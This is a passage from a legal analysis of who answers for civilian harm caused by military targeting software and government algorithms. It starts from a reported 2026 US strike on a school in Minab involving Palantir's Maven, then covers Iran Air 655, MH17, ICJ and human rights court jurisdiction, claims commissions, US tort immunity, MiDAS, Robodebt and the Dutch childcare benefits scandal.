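A more damaging allegation followed in July 2026. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster Press TV that credits CNN, states that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), from the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, adds that they did so knowingly. Both accounts are second-hand. As described, the warnings were about the age of the data and did not identify this building as a school. Still, overriding a warning may be reckless, while a commander who never receives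 a note is at most careless.

Other reported failings concern staff and time. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to the summary, the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

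### What part did AI play?

The Minab attack did not use an autonomous weapon, since a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have given it. The software under suspicion, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to hit a target, and generated plans of attack. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven let personnel plan strikes in minutes instead of hours or days.

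It is less clear how far the software chose targets. Maven incorporated Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Officials told the newspaper that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web.

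The later Bloomberg account gives AI a larger role, but not the one in the newsletter's headline. As Erfan summarises it, investigators listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent data about Minab, and it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that an automated check was technically possible, but does not prove that one was available in February.

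It is therefore reasonably clear that US forces used Maven in the campaign and that the record for this building was wrong. It is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, whether either had access to the 2019 note, or whether anyone asked the software to look for changes. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images.

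These gaps matter less to the responsibility of the United States than one might expect. Those who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to verify the target. They needed to check an old record if they copied it by hand, and they needed a good reason if they assumed that Maven would check it. AI's role would matter more to a claim against Palantir, or to the prosecution of an officer who had reasonably trusted the system.

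### Breach, crime or neither

The US government has not officially accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. In April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the matter was under investigation. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified that the school strike "correlated with a US strike" and described the school as an active IRGC base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress were pressing for the results. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

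Cooper's description would not be a full defence even if it were accurate. A school does not become a military objective just because it is on an active base, and planners who knew that children were there would have had to weigh their lives under the rule of proportionality.

On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its report, A/HRC/63/61. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes its main conclusions. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians. It rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray, and concluded that US forces had targeted the school building itself without properly verifying what it was. It called that failure "beyond mere negligence"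 and held that the United States had acted wilfully, with "the requisite mental element of recklessness".

The mission reached the same legal conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United States denies carrying out that strike. The mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

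The finding comes from a fact-finding mission, not a court, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The label "indiscriminate" is also open to question, because an indiscriminate attack is typically not aimed at a specific military objective, and here a precise missile hit the building its planners had selected. A failure to take precautions describes the reported facts more naturally. The mission's view can still be defended on the ground that people who strike a building without finding out what it is cannot claim to have directed the attack at a military objective.

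Just Security agrees with the mission that the strike was probably unlawful but disagrees about the crime. It finds doing "everything feasible" hard to reconcile with relying on data that was years out of date, for a fixed site whose change of use was visible in ordinary satellite images. Failing to do everything feasible would be a breach in itself, whether or not an honest mistake also breaks the rule of distinction. But a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. Just Security thinks a more realistic charge against any individual is dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law that can be based on negligence.

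Much of this disagreement comes from applying different legal tests. The mission accepted recklessness as enough, as the Yugoslavia tribunal seems to have done, while Just Security applied the stricter test of the International Criminal Court. The facts may also differ from those Just Security assumed. It doubted that commanders could be liable without evidence that they had been specifically warned about the misclassification. If the July reports are right, commanders had at least a general warning about old data, which strengthens the case for recklessness but doesn't show that anyone knew about the school.

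Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Such a failure is the strongest basis for holding the United States responsible, because it requires neither intent nor recklessness. It also answers the American good-faith argument under US doctrine itself, which excuses only reasonable beliefs. The government could still argue that the pace of the opening attack made checking every target impracticable. That argument would be hard to make here, because the building had been a school for about ten years and could not move, unless the government could show why it had to be hit that morning.

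The later missiles raise a separate issue, because planners must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Just Security notes that nobody has publicly established whether officers saw the result of the first impact before the next missile struck, or whether the whole sequence was programmed in advance. Witnesses told Airwars' sources that the gap between the first two was a minute or less, which may have been too short for anyone to act. But an army that chooses such a sequence gives up the chance to reconsider, and that choice must itself satisfy the duty of precaution. An autonomous weapon that fires repeatedly without reporting back would present the same problem.

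### Proving a breach from the outside

Missile fragments and video indicate that the United States carried out the Minab strike, and satellite images and a school website show that the building was a school. Outsiders established this without the Pentagon's help. This evidence would probably be enough to prove a breach if the rule of distinction prohibits any strike on a civilian object, even a mistaken one.

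A breach of a duty of care is harder to prove because the claimant needs to know what the attackers knew and did. The evidence includes the target file and its date, any warning on the screen and who dismissed it, the time spent on approval, and the log of what Maven displayed. The US government controls all of it. This secrecy makes the dispute over honest mistakes more important, because if a reasonable mistake is an excuse, the state that made it also holds most of the proof of whether it was reasonable.

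Minab is unusually favourable to a claimant because the information that would have corrected the error was public. Suppose instead that an autonomous weapon misreads a heat signature at night. No satellite archive will show what its sensor detected, and there may be no operator to interview about the choice of target. Without the weapon's log, a lawyer could prove that a civilian died but could not establish whether the cause was a defect that testing should have revealed, an enemy's trick or a reasonable error.

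International courts have limited means of dealing with a state that alone holds the evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when the other side had exclusive control of the territory where the events happened. A lawyer could argue by analogy that exclusive control of the data should have the same effect. But in the same case the United Kingdom refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. In the 2007 genocide case, Serbia supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the Court declined to order it to produce the full text. Human rights courts are more willing to require an explanation from a government when only its officials know what happened.

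The press reports about Minab would give a claimant only limited help. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated press reports with caution and used them mainly to support other evidence. It gave more weight to officials' statements against their own state's interest. Cooper's testimony that the school strike correlated with a US strike might count as such a statement, and so carry more weight than an article based on anonymous sources.

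States have a duty to investigate. Just Security derives it from customary law and the Pentagon's own rules, and argues that the law also requires the investigation to be independent and its results to be published. The rules it cites don't go that far. They concern investigating and, where appropriate, prosecuting suspected war crimes, so a state could arguably comply with them and keep its report secret. According to a US official cited by Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. More than 120 days later, the administration had released no formal findings.

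## Who can claim against a state under international law?

Under Article 31 of the ILC Articles, a responsible state owes full reparation for moral damage, such as grief, as well as material damage. Boutin points out that the state must also end the wrongful conduct and offer appropriate guarantees against a repeat. With a faulty weapon, that could mean withdrawing the software until engineers have fixed it, which may matter more than money to people who still live under the drones.

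Article 34 lists three forms of reparation: restitution, compensation and satisfaction. Restitution means restoring the earlier situation, for example by returning a fishing boat. Under Article 35 it comes first, unless it is impossible, as when someone has been killed, or the burden is wholly out of proportion to the benefit. Compensation, under Article 36, covers any damage that can be valued in money, including lost earnings and medical bills. Satisfaction, under Article 37, addresses harm that money cannot repair, and can be as little as an acknowledgement of the breach or an expression of regret. Reparation is meant to repair harm, not to punish, so a state owes no more for a reckless breach than for an accidental one that causes the same loss.

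Article 91 of Additional Protocol I applies the same idea to war. A party that violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for everything its armed forces do. The United States is not bound by the protocol, but it is a party to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which contains almost the same rule. Neither text identifies who should receive the money.

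### Whose claim is it?

Traditionally, the victim's state can claim. When a government takes up an injured citizen's case, a practice called diplomatic protection, the law treats the injury as one done to the state itself. The government can therefore press the claim, settle it cheaply or drop it for the sake of a trade deal. Usually the victim must first have tried the courts of the state that did the harm. Of the four people the patrol drone shot, the fisherman and the farmer have governments that could claim for them, but the soldier and the resident near the test range do not if they are citizens of the state that injured them.

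Some lawyers argue that victims also have a right of their own. In 2001 the ICJ accepted that a treaty between states can give rights directly to individuals. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the West Bank, it said that Israel had to compensate the people and companies the construction had harmed. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted principles calling for reparation to victims of serious violations of humanitarian law. It would also be odd if rules meant to protect civilians gave rights only to governments.

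The opposing argument relies on how states behave. After wars, they have usually settled for lump sums or waived claims, often without asking the victims. In a 2012 ruling on a dispute between Germany and Italy over Nazi-era crimes, the ICJ referred to this practice and found it hard to see a mandatory rule that every victim must receive full compensation. It did not decide whether individuals have a right they can enforce. National courts have mostly rejected claims based directly on the Hague rule or Article 91.

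The practice is strong evidence that victims generally cannot enforce such a right, but weaker evidence that they have none. The ICJ took a middle position in 2012, when it ordered the Democratic Republic of the Congo to pay Guinea $95,000 for detaining and expelling Ahmadou Diallo, a Guinean businessman, but stressed that the money was meant to repair his injury. Whether victims hold the right themselves matters most when governments make peace, because it is harder for a government to justify waiving a claim that belongs to someone else.

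### The Court needs consent

The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and only if both have consented. States can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, joining a treaty that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court, or filing a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force, and it contains exceptions. The United States withdrew its declaration after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it.

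A state that wants to sue a major military power usually has to find a treaty with a clause that allows the suit, and then frame its complaint as a breach of that treaty. Ukraine's ICJ case against Russia rests on the Genocide Convention, which Verfassungsblog (2025) describes as "a rather narrow corridor of jurisdiction". Iran once had a friendship treaty with the United States that allowed such suits, but the United States terminated it after 2018, so Iran cannot use it to sue over Minab.

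The Court can award substantial sums for war damage when it has jurisdiction. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in the war there, including $225 million for deaths and other harm to people. It had jurisdiction because both states had filed general declarations.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which linked radar, computers and missiles, could engage some threats automatically, but that day humans made the decision with its help. The crew judged what the aircraft was, and the captain, Will Rogers, authorised the shot.

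US Navy investigators later compared Aegis's sensor recordings with what the crew had said. The aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew came to believe that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up another aircraft. An officer looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. Others called out a falling altitude.

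The large screens in the command room did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitudes on a small display to find out. Some later analysts also blame the system's handling of track numbers. It had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a distant US aircraft that was descending, so a sailor who typed in the old number could have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. The airliner's crew did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency the airliner could not receive. Minutes after detecting the airliner, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

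The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They attributed the mistake to stress and to the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to an attack they expected, but also recommended better displays. That recommendation somewhat weakens the conclusion that the fault lay with the crew and not the machine, because the designers had built a system that tracked the aircraft's climb but made it hard to see. Requiring a human to approve each shot protects civilians only if the approver has time to think and can read the relevant information. The disaster does not show that full autonomy would have been safer, since software programmed to treat an approaching, unresponsive aircraft as hostile might also have fired.

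Iran first asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, for a condemnation. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016), Iran was unhappy with the response and turned to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), relying initially on two aviation treaties. It sued on 17 May 1989, and the United States objected that the Court had no jurisdiction. The ICJ's case summary, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, records that the judges had set a hearing on those objections for September 1994, but the two governments asked to postpone it so they could negotiate. They settled in February 1996, so the Court never ruled on its jurisdiction or on whether the crew's mistake broke international law.

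Under the *Settlement Agreement* published by the International Court of Justice, the United States paid $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. The Spokesman-Review reported that families would receive $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. Those rates add up to exactly $61.8 million if 164 of the dead were wage earners and 84 were not. The average is about $249,000 per victim. US officials told the newspaper that the other $70 million settled banking claims. Iran's state news agency said that $30 million was for the aircraft, but the US officials denied this.

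The agreement notes that the United States had expressed "deep regret", but it contains no admission of a breach and is not to serve as a legal precedent. Relatives who sued in the United States lost, but the families got money because Iran had found a treaty under which it could sue and the US government was willing to settle nearly eight years after the shooting.

### Human rights courts and strikes abroad

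Human rights courts offer a second route, and individuals can use some of them without their government's help. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals as well as states, usually after the national courts have dealt with the matter. It cannot hear complaints against the United States, China or Israel, because they are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Even a party owes the convention's rights only to people within its "jurisdiction", which here means a certain relationship of authority or control between the state and the person.

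In Banković (2001), the court dismissed a claim over a NATO air strike on a television station in Belgrade that had killed 16 people. Jurisdiction was mainly territorial, it held, and dropping a bomb on people did not by itself bring them within it. Al-Skeini (2011) went the other way for Iraqis killed during British security operations in Basra, because the United Kingdom was an occupying power and had taken over some of the functions of a government there. In Georgia v. Russia (II), decided in 2021, the court found no jurisdiction over the military operations of the five-day war of 2008. Armies had been fighting for control in what it called a "context of chaos", so neither side controlled the area. (A duty to investigate deaths can exist even so, as the court accepted for a German-ordered strike in Hanan v. Germany.)

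These rulings gave more protection to people shot by foreign soldiers at a checkpoint than to people bombed from the air. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025), the European Court of Human Rights narrowed this difference. It held that Russia had jurisdiction over Ukrainians affected by its military attacks between 2014 and September 2022, when it ceased to be bound by the convention. The court found the extensive, strategically planned attacks "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos".

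Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, concludes that launching sustained, organised attacks is now enough to bring their victims under the convention. The judgment seems narrower, because the court relied on Russia's aim of acquiring and keeping control over Ukrainian territory, and it described Banković without overruling it. The victim of a single remote strike by a state that does not want the territory is therefore probably still outside that state's jurisdiction. This is odd, because the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the attacker wants the territory.

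France and the United Kingdom, which intervened in the case, wanted an even narrower rule. As Khachatryan describes their position, a state should have jurisdiction only where it controls the territory or physically holds the person, and the United Kingdom warned that a broader test would expose battlefield decisions to unlimited review. Their concern has some merit, because human rights judges would be reviewing decisions that states wrote a separate body of law to govern. But the court already uses that law to interpret the right to life in war, so it could extend jurisdiction without applying peacetime policing rules to a battle.

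The fisherman, shot in peacetime, has a better argument for jurisdiction than a bombing victim. The court has accepted jurisdiction over isolated acts abroad that involve "an element of proximity". In Carter v. Russia (2021), it also accepted jurisdiction over the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London, because the killers had physical power over his life at close range. A drone may hover close to the one man it selects while its crew sits a thousand kilometres away. The court has not decided whether the drone's proximity would count.

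Other human rights bodies read jurisdiction more broadly. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states must respect the right to life of people abroad whom their military activities affect directly and in a reasonably foreseeable way. In 1999 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held Cuba responsible for shooting down two small civilian planes in international airspace, a case similar to the fisherman's. But the United States rejects the Committee's view, and neither body can force a government to pay.

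### Another airliner

The 2025 judgment also covered Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a Russian-supplied Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. People launched the missile, most likely believing the aircraft was military, but *War Torts* had used the disaster to ask who would be accountable if an autonomous weapon had fired it. Jurisdiction was easier to establish for MH17 because Russia had effective control over the launch site.

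The launcher's radar could recognise the operator's own military aircraft as friends, but it classed everything else as a foe. The court held that using the launcher without another way to identify targets violated both distinction and the duty to take precautions. The same reasoning would apply to an autonomous weapon whose sensors cannot tell civilians from soldiers. On the *Vincennes*, by contrast, the system's data pointed to a civilian aircraft and the crew misread it, so Iran would have had to prove a different kind of failure.

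The judges expressly left open whether an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a strike on civilians, because nobody had shown that Russia made one. Only Russia knew what its side had done to check the target, and it gave the court no information, so the court inferred that there had been no other checks. This approach is much more useful to claimants than the ICJ's caution about secret documents.

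The judgment against Russia has not yet led to compensation. The court postponed its decision on compensation, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said of the ruling, "we consider it void" (*European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*). More than 9,500 individual cases against Russia had been waiting for the ruling, according to The Global Legal Post's *European Court of Human Rights holds Russia accountable for human rights violations*.

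### Claims commissions

Courts are badly suited to hundreds of thousands of claims, so states sometimes create a special body to process them. The largest was the UN Compensation Commission, which the Security Council set up in 1991 after declaring Iraq liable for any direct loss from its invasion of Kuwait. The commission awarded about $52.4 billion on roughly 1.5 million claims and made its last payment in 2022. The money came from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, at first 30%.

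Claimants did not have to prove that any particular attack was unlawful, because the invasion itself was the wrong. Losses from either side's military operations counted, so a Kuwaiti hit by a stray American bomb could claim from the Iraqi fund. This avoided arguments about whether a mistake was reasonable. A simple procedure paid a fixed $2,500 for a death or serious injury, up to $10,000 per family, and people with more evidence could seek more.

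Iraqi citizens generally could not claim from the fund. This excluded the families of some 400 civilians who died in February 1991 when US aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which American planners had taken for a command bunker. The scheme also depended on a defeated state with oil to sell and a Security Council willing to act. Any permanent member could veto a similar scheme against itself or an ally.

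Two states can instead set up a commission by agreement, as Eritrea and Ethiopia did. In 2009 their commission awarded about $174 million to Ethiopia and $164 million to Eritrea, but neither state appears to have paid.

Ukraine's supporters are trying to build a compensation system without Russia's consent. A Register of Damage in The Hague began accepting claims in April 2024. By late September 2026 it had received 195,000 claims and recorded about 65,000, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026). The register only checks whether claims are eligible. An International Claims Commission would decide what each person should get, and a compensation fund would pay it. The claims concern loss from Russia's aggression since February 2022, so a family will probably not have to show that a particular drone strike broke the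 targeting rules. The starting date excludes claims for the passengers of MH17, which was shot down in 2014.

The convention creating the commission opened for signature on 16 December 2025. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reported on 1 October that 40 countries and the European Union had signed it, but only nine countries and the EU had ratified it. The commission needs 25 ratifications and enough funding to start work. About ten more countries had told Ukraine that they planned to ratify soon.

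The fund is the harder part, because Russia has not agreed to contribute. In September a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) proposed using Russian state assets (PACE, *Russian assets should be used to pay Ukraine potentially ‘billions’ in compensation*). As of the ZMINA report, the system had not paid anyone.

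## Can people sue when a government's civilian software harms them?

People harmed by their own government's software usually have to sue in their own country's courts, where the result depends on how far the law allows claims against the state. In the United States, the main law for claims against federal agencies is the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA). Different rules cover states and cities, which run unemployment benefits and most police forces.

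### What the FTCA allows

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), a person can claim money from the United States when a federal employee causes injury, death or loss of property through a negligent or wrongful act at work. The government is liable if a private person would be liable in similar circumstances under the law of the place where the act occurred. A claim about a federal hospital in Ohio therefore depends on Ohio's law of negligence.

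The comparison with a private person works well for hospitals and delivery vans, but less well for things only governments do, such as stopping a state pension. For Social Security, Congress also requires people to use a separate review procedure, which can restore missed payments but does not compensate someone who lost a home while waiting for them.

Software is not an employee, so the claimant has to identify something people did carelessly. Proving the program was defective is not enough, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the FTCA does not allow claims based on strict liability.

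The act also excludes independent contractors. To decide whether a contractor counts as an employee, most courts ask whether the government had the power to supervise its daily operations and control its work in detail, according to Contino and Kuersten. A firm that writes code in its own offices would rarely count. If one of its programmers made the mistake, the victim has to sue the firm, which may have its own defences. The victim can sue the government only over what officials did, such as choosing, testing and supervising the software. These are the decisions most likely to fall under the discretionary function exception.

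The victim usually cannot sue the official instead, because federal employees are personally immune from ordinary tort claims even when an exception also protects the government.

### The exception for policy choices

The discretionary function exception is meant to stop judges from second-guessing policy through damages suits. Its two-step test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz et al. v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family sued over the government's decisions to license the vaccine and release the batch.

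A court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a federal statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action, the official had no discretion for the exception to protect. If the official did have a choice, the court asks whether it was a judgment based on public policy, which is the kind the exception is meant to shield. The family's suit could go ahead because they alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data the law required.

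The second step became harder for claimants after *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a Supreme Court case about the supervision of a failing savings bank. The Court held that the exception covers day-to-day management as well as high-level planning. It also created a strong presumption that when the rules give an official discretion, the official's choices are grounded in policy. The test is whether the decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", and lower courts generally don't ask whether anyone actually considered policy.

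Sisk (2025) criticises this approach in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government*, using the example of an aggressive mountain goat in Olympic National Park. Staff had known about the goat for four years, and one had warned in writing that it might only be a matter of time before someone was hurt. The goat later killed a hiker. The government's lawyers argued that visitors liked to see mountain goats, and the court dismissed the widow's claim without requiring proof that this was why the park had left the goat there.

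Sisk counted 84 federal appeals between 2014 and 2023 that raised the policy question. In six, the court avoided it by finding that a mandatory duty left the government no discretion. The government won 69 of the other 78, or 88%. These figures do not show how often injured people lose overall, since agencies may settle strong claims before an appeal. Sisk accepts that some of the 69 cases might have ended the same way under a narrower test.

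Sisk would protect a decision only if an actual policy judgment caused it. The present test has the advantage that judges need not investigate what officials were thinking. But Sisk's reading seems to fit the purpose of the exception better, because a judge can't second-guess a policy judgment that nobody made.

### Four decisions about one program

Suppose a federal agency buys software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud.

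A government's decision to buy civilian software is probably immune from suit. The closest example is *Smith v. United States* (2014), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio. The Department of Veterans Affairs used ordinary record software that neither made nor recommended decisions. A radiologist working for an outside company viewed scans on one monitor while dictating into a report on another. If several patients' files were open, the radiologist had to check that the names matched. According to the government, the radiologist described another patient's tumour in William Smith's report. Smith's widow alleged that he then had an unnecessary operation to remove his pituitary gland and died.

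One of the widow's claims was that the department should have had a system that prevented such mistakes. The judge dismissed that claim because no rule prescribed how to design the system and the statutes left the department to balance cost against quality of care. The judge presumed that the design was based on policy, without requiring evidence that officials had considered the risk of a mix-up. Other judges need not follow a district court's ruling, but an agency defending its choice of AI software would cite it.

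Setting the error threshold is even more clearly a policy choice. Suppose 10,000 of a million claims are fraudulent. At a low threshold, the software catches 90% of the fraud but flags 2% of honest claimants, so it flags 9,000 cheats and 19,800 honest people. At a higher threshold, it catches 70% of the fraud and flags 0.2% of honest claimants, which is 7,000 cheats and 1,980 honest people. Choosing the lower threshold means accepting 17,820 more false accusations to catch 2,000 more cheats. The exception protects an official's weighing of public money against harm to individuals, however badly it is done. If the agency kept the supplier's default threshold without anyone there choosing it, the present test would probably still protect the agency, while Sisk's would not.

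An agency that ignores a mandatory testing rule has a much weaker defense. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished three versions of the Berkovitz family's complaint about safety standards, each with a parallel in software. If officials approve software without deciding whether it meets a required standard, or after finding that it doesn't, the discretionary function exception does not protect the government. If they test it and wrongly conclude that it passes, the exception applies only if that conclusion involved policy judgment.

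A claimant's chances in court therefore depend heavily on how the testing rule is worded. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but gave them considerable freedom in how to test and allowed waivers. A rule that barred agencies from using software that wrongly flags more than 1% of honest claimants would be much more useful to a claimant who sues.

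Courts have ruled both ways in cases about known faults. Contino and Kuersten report that the exception does not cover simple laziness or inattention, such as an inspector taking a smoke break instead of checking a machine, or a naval base letting toxic mould grow on food. But Sisk describes a woman who was injured by the closing doors of a hospital lift and alleged that staff had failed to pass on complaints about them. The court dismissed her claim because the decision not to slow the doors could have been a judgment about efficiency or cost. A claimant harmed by a known software fault would do best to show that someone forgot to install a repair the agency had already approved, because that is hard to describe as policy.

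### The wrong house

In October 2017, FBI agents broke into Trina Martin's home in Atlanta before dawn and pointed guns at her and her partner, Toi Cliatt, while her seven-year-old son screamed in another room. They were looking for a suspected gang member who lived a few houses away. The team leader later blamed his GPS device. The device was an ordinary navigation aid, not an autonomous system or software that proposes suspects, but the agents relied on it without checking the house number. The number was clearly visible on the mailbox, according to *Martin v. United States*, a page by the family's lawyers at the Institute for Justice. The leader had thrown the device away, so the family could not test his explanation.

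The family's suit reached the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously in June 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States* summarises the two holdings. The Court ruled for the family by rejecting the government's defence under the Supremacy Clause, the constitutional rule that federal law overrides state law. The regional appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, had allowed that defence. But the Court ruled against the family on the discretionary function exception, which they still had to overcome. In 1974, after several abusive federal raids, Congress had amended the FTCA to allow claims over intentional wrongs by federal law enforcement officers, such as false arrest. The Court held that this amendment does not override the exception.

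They have not done so yet. On 7 October 2026, an Eleventh Circuit panel held that the government was immune but let the claim against the team leader proceed (Thanawala 2026, *Appeals court says Atlanta family cannot take the government to trial*). The panel said a reasonable jury could find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake and had therefore violated the family's constitutional rights. Federal employees' immunity does not cover constitutional claims.

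Oddly, a raid that a jury could find unconstitutional still counts as protected discretion. Contino and Kuersten explain that most appeals courts to consider the point have held that officials have no discretion to violate the Constitution, but the Eleventh Circuit is in the minority. The panel's judges urged the full court to reconsider its precedents, and the family's lawyer plans to request this. The disagreement also matters when an agency uses software that, for example, discriminates by race. In most of the country, the exception would not protect the agency if that use was unconstitutional, though the victim would still need a claim under state tort law.

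### Fraud by formula

Michigan introduced its unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, in October 2013. It applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not give a satisfactory answer, the software could find them guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take wages and tax refunds to collect it.

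The state's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings. About 85% of the 40,195 made by the software alone up to August 2015 were wrong, as were about 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement. Human checks were far from sufficient, but the figures don't measure exactly how much they helped, because the agency may have given staff different kinds of cases.

Victims had trouble finding a law to sue under. The FTCA does not apply to states, and the main federal civil rights statute does not allow damages against them. Grant Bauserman and others relied instead on the due process guarantee in Michigan's constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can recover damages from the state for violating the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to the legislature or the legislature has provided another adequate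 remedy. The ruling, which applies only in Michigan, was four to three, and the dissenters thought that creating such a remedy was the legislature's job. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Australia's Robodebt scheme also used a fixed formula. Suppose someone received benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the other 13. The formula averaged this income over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 430,000 people this way and collected about A$750 million.

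After the government conceded in 2019 that it had no lawful basis for one such debt, it began to refund the money and cancel the debts. In November 2020 it settled a class action by adding A$112 million in compensation, or roughly A$260 a person, without admitting liability. The claimants had a good case for recovering money taken without legal authority, but their negligence case was weaker because it was doubtful that the government owed welfare recipients a duty of care.

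A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She did not recommend a compensation scheme and thought the money would be better spent on higher benefits. But her inquiry produced evidence that senior officials had known of the legal problems. The victims' lawyers used that evidence to reopen the case and allege misfeasance in public office, a tort that covers knowing abuse of power. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or about A$1,100 a person.

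### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit with a risk model that had learned from past correct and incorrect applications. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores, so this was a decision-support system. Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

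The model was only part of the problem. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, without using an algorithm. The authority read the law as requiring parents who could not prove a small payment towards the cost of childcare to repay the entire benefit for the year, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes and fell deeply into debt. It's unclear how many of them the model had selected.

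The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, made matters worse by upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had done so for too long. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and let those with greater losses claim more. It has recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, and the compensation scheme has cost billions of euros, but many families have waited years for a final decision.

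The Dutch privacy regulator also fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The fine established that the authority had broken the law but did not compensate any of the parents.

### Arrests after facial recognition

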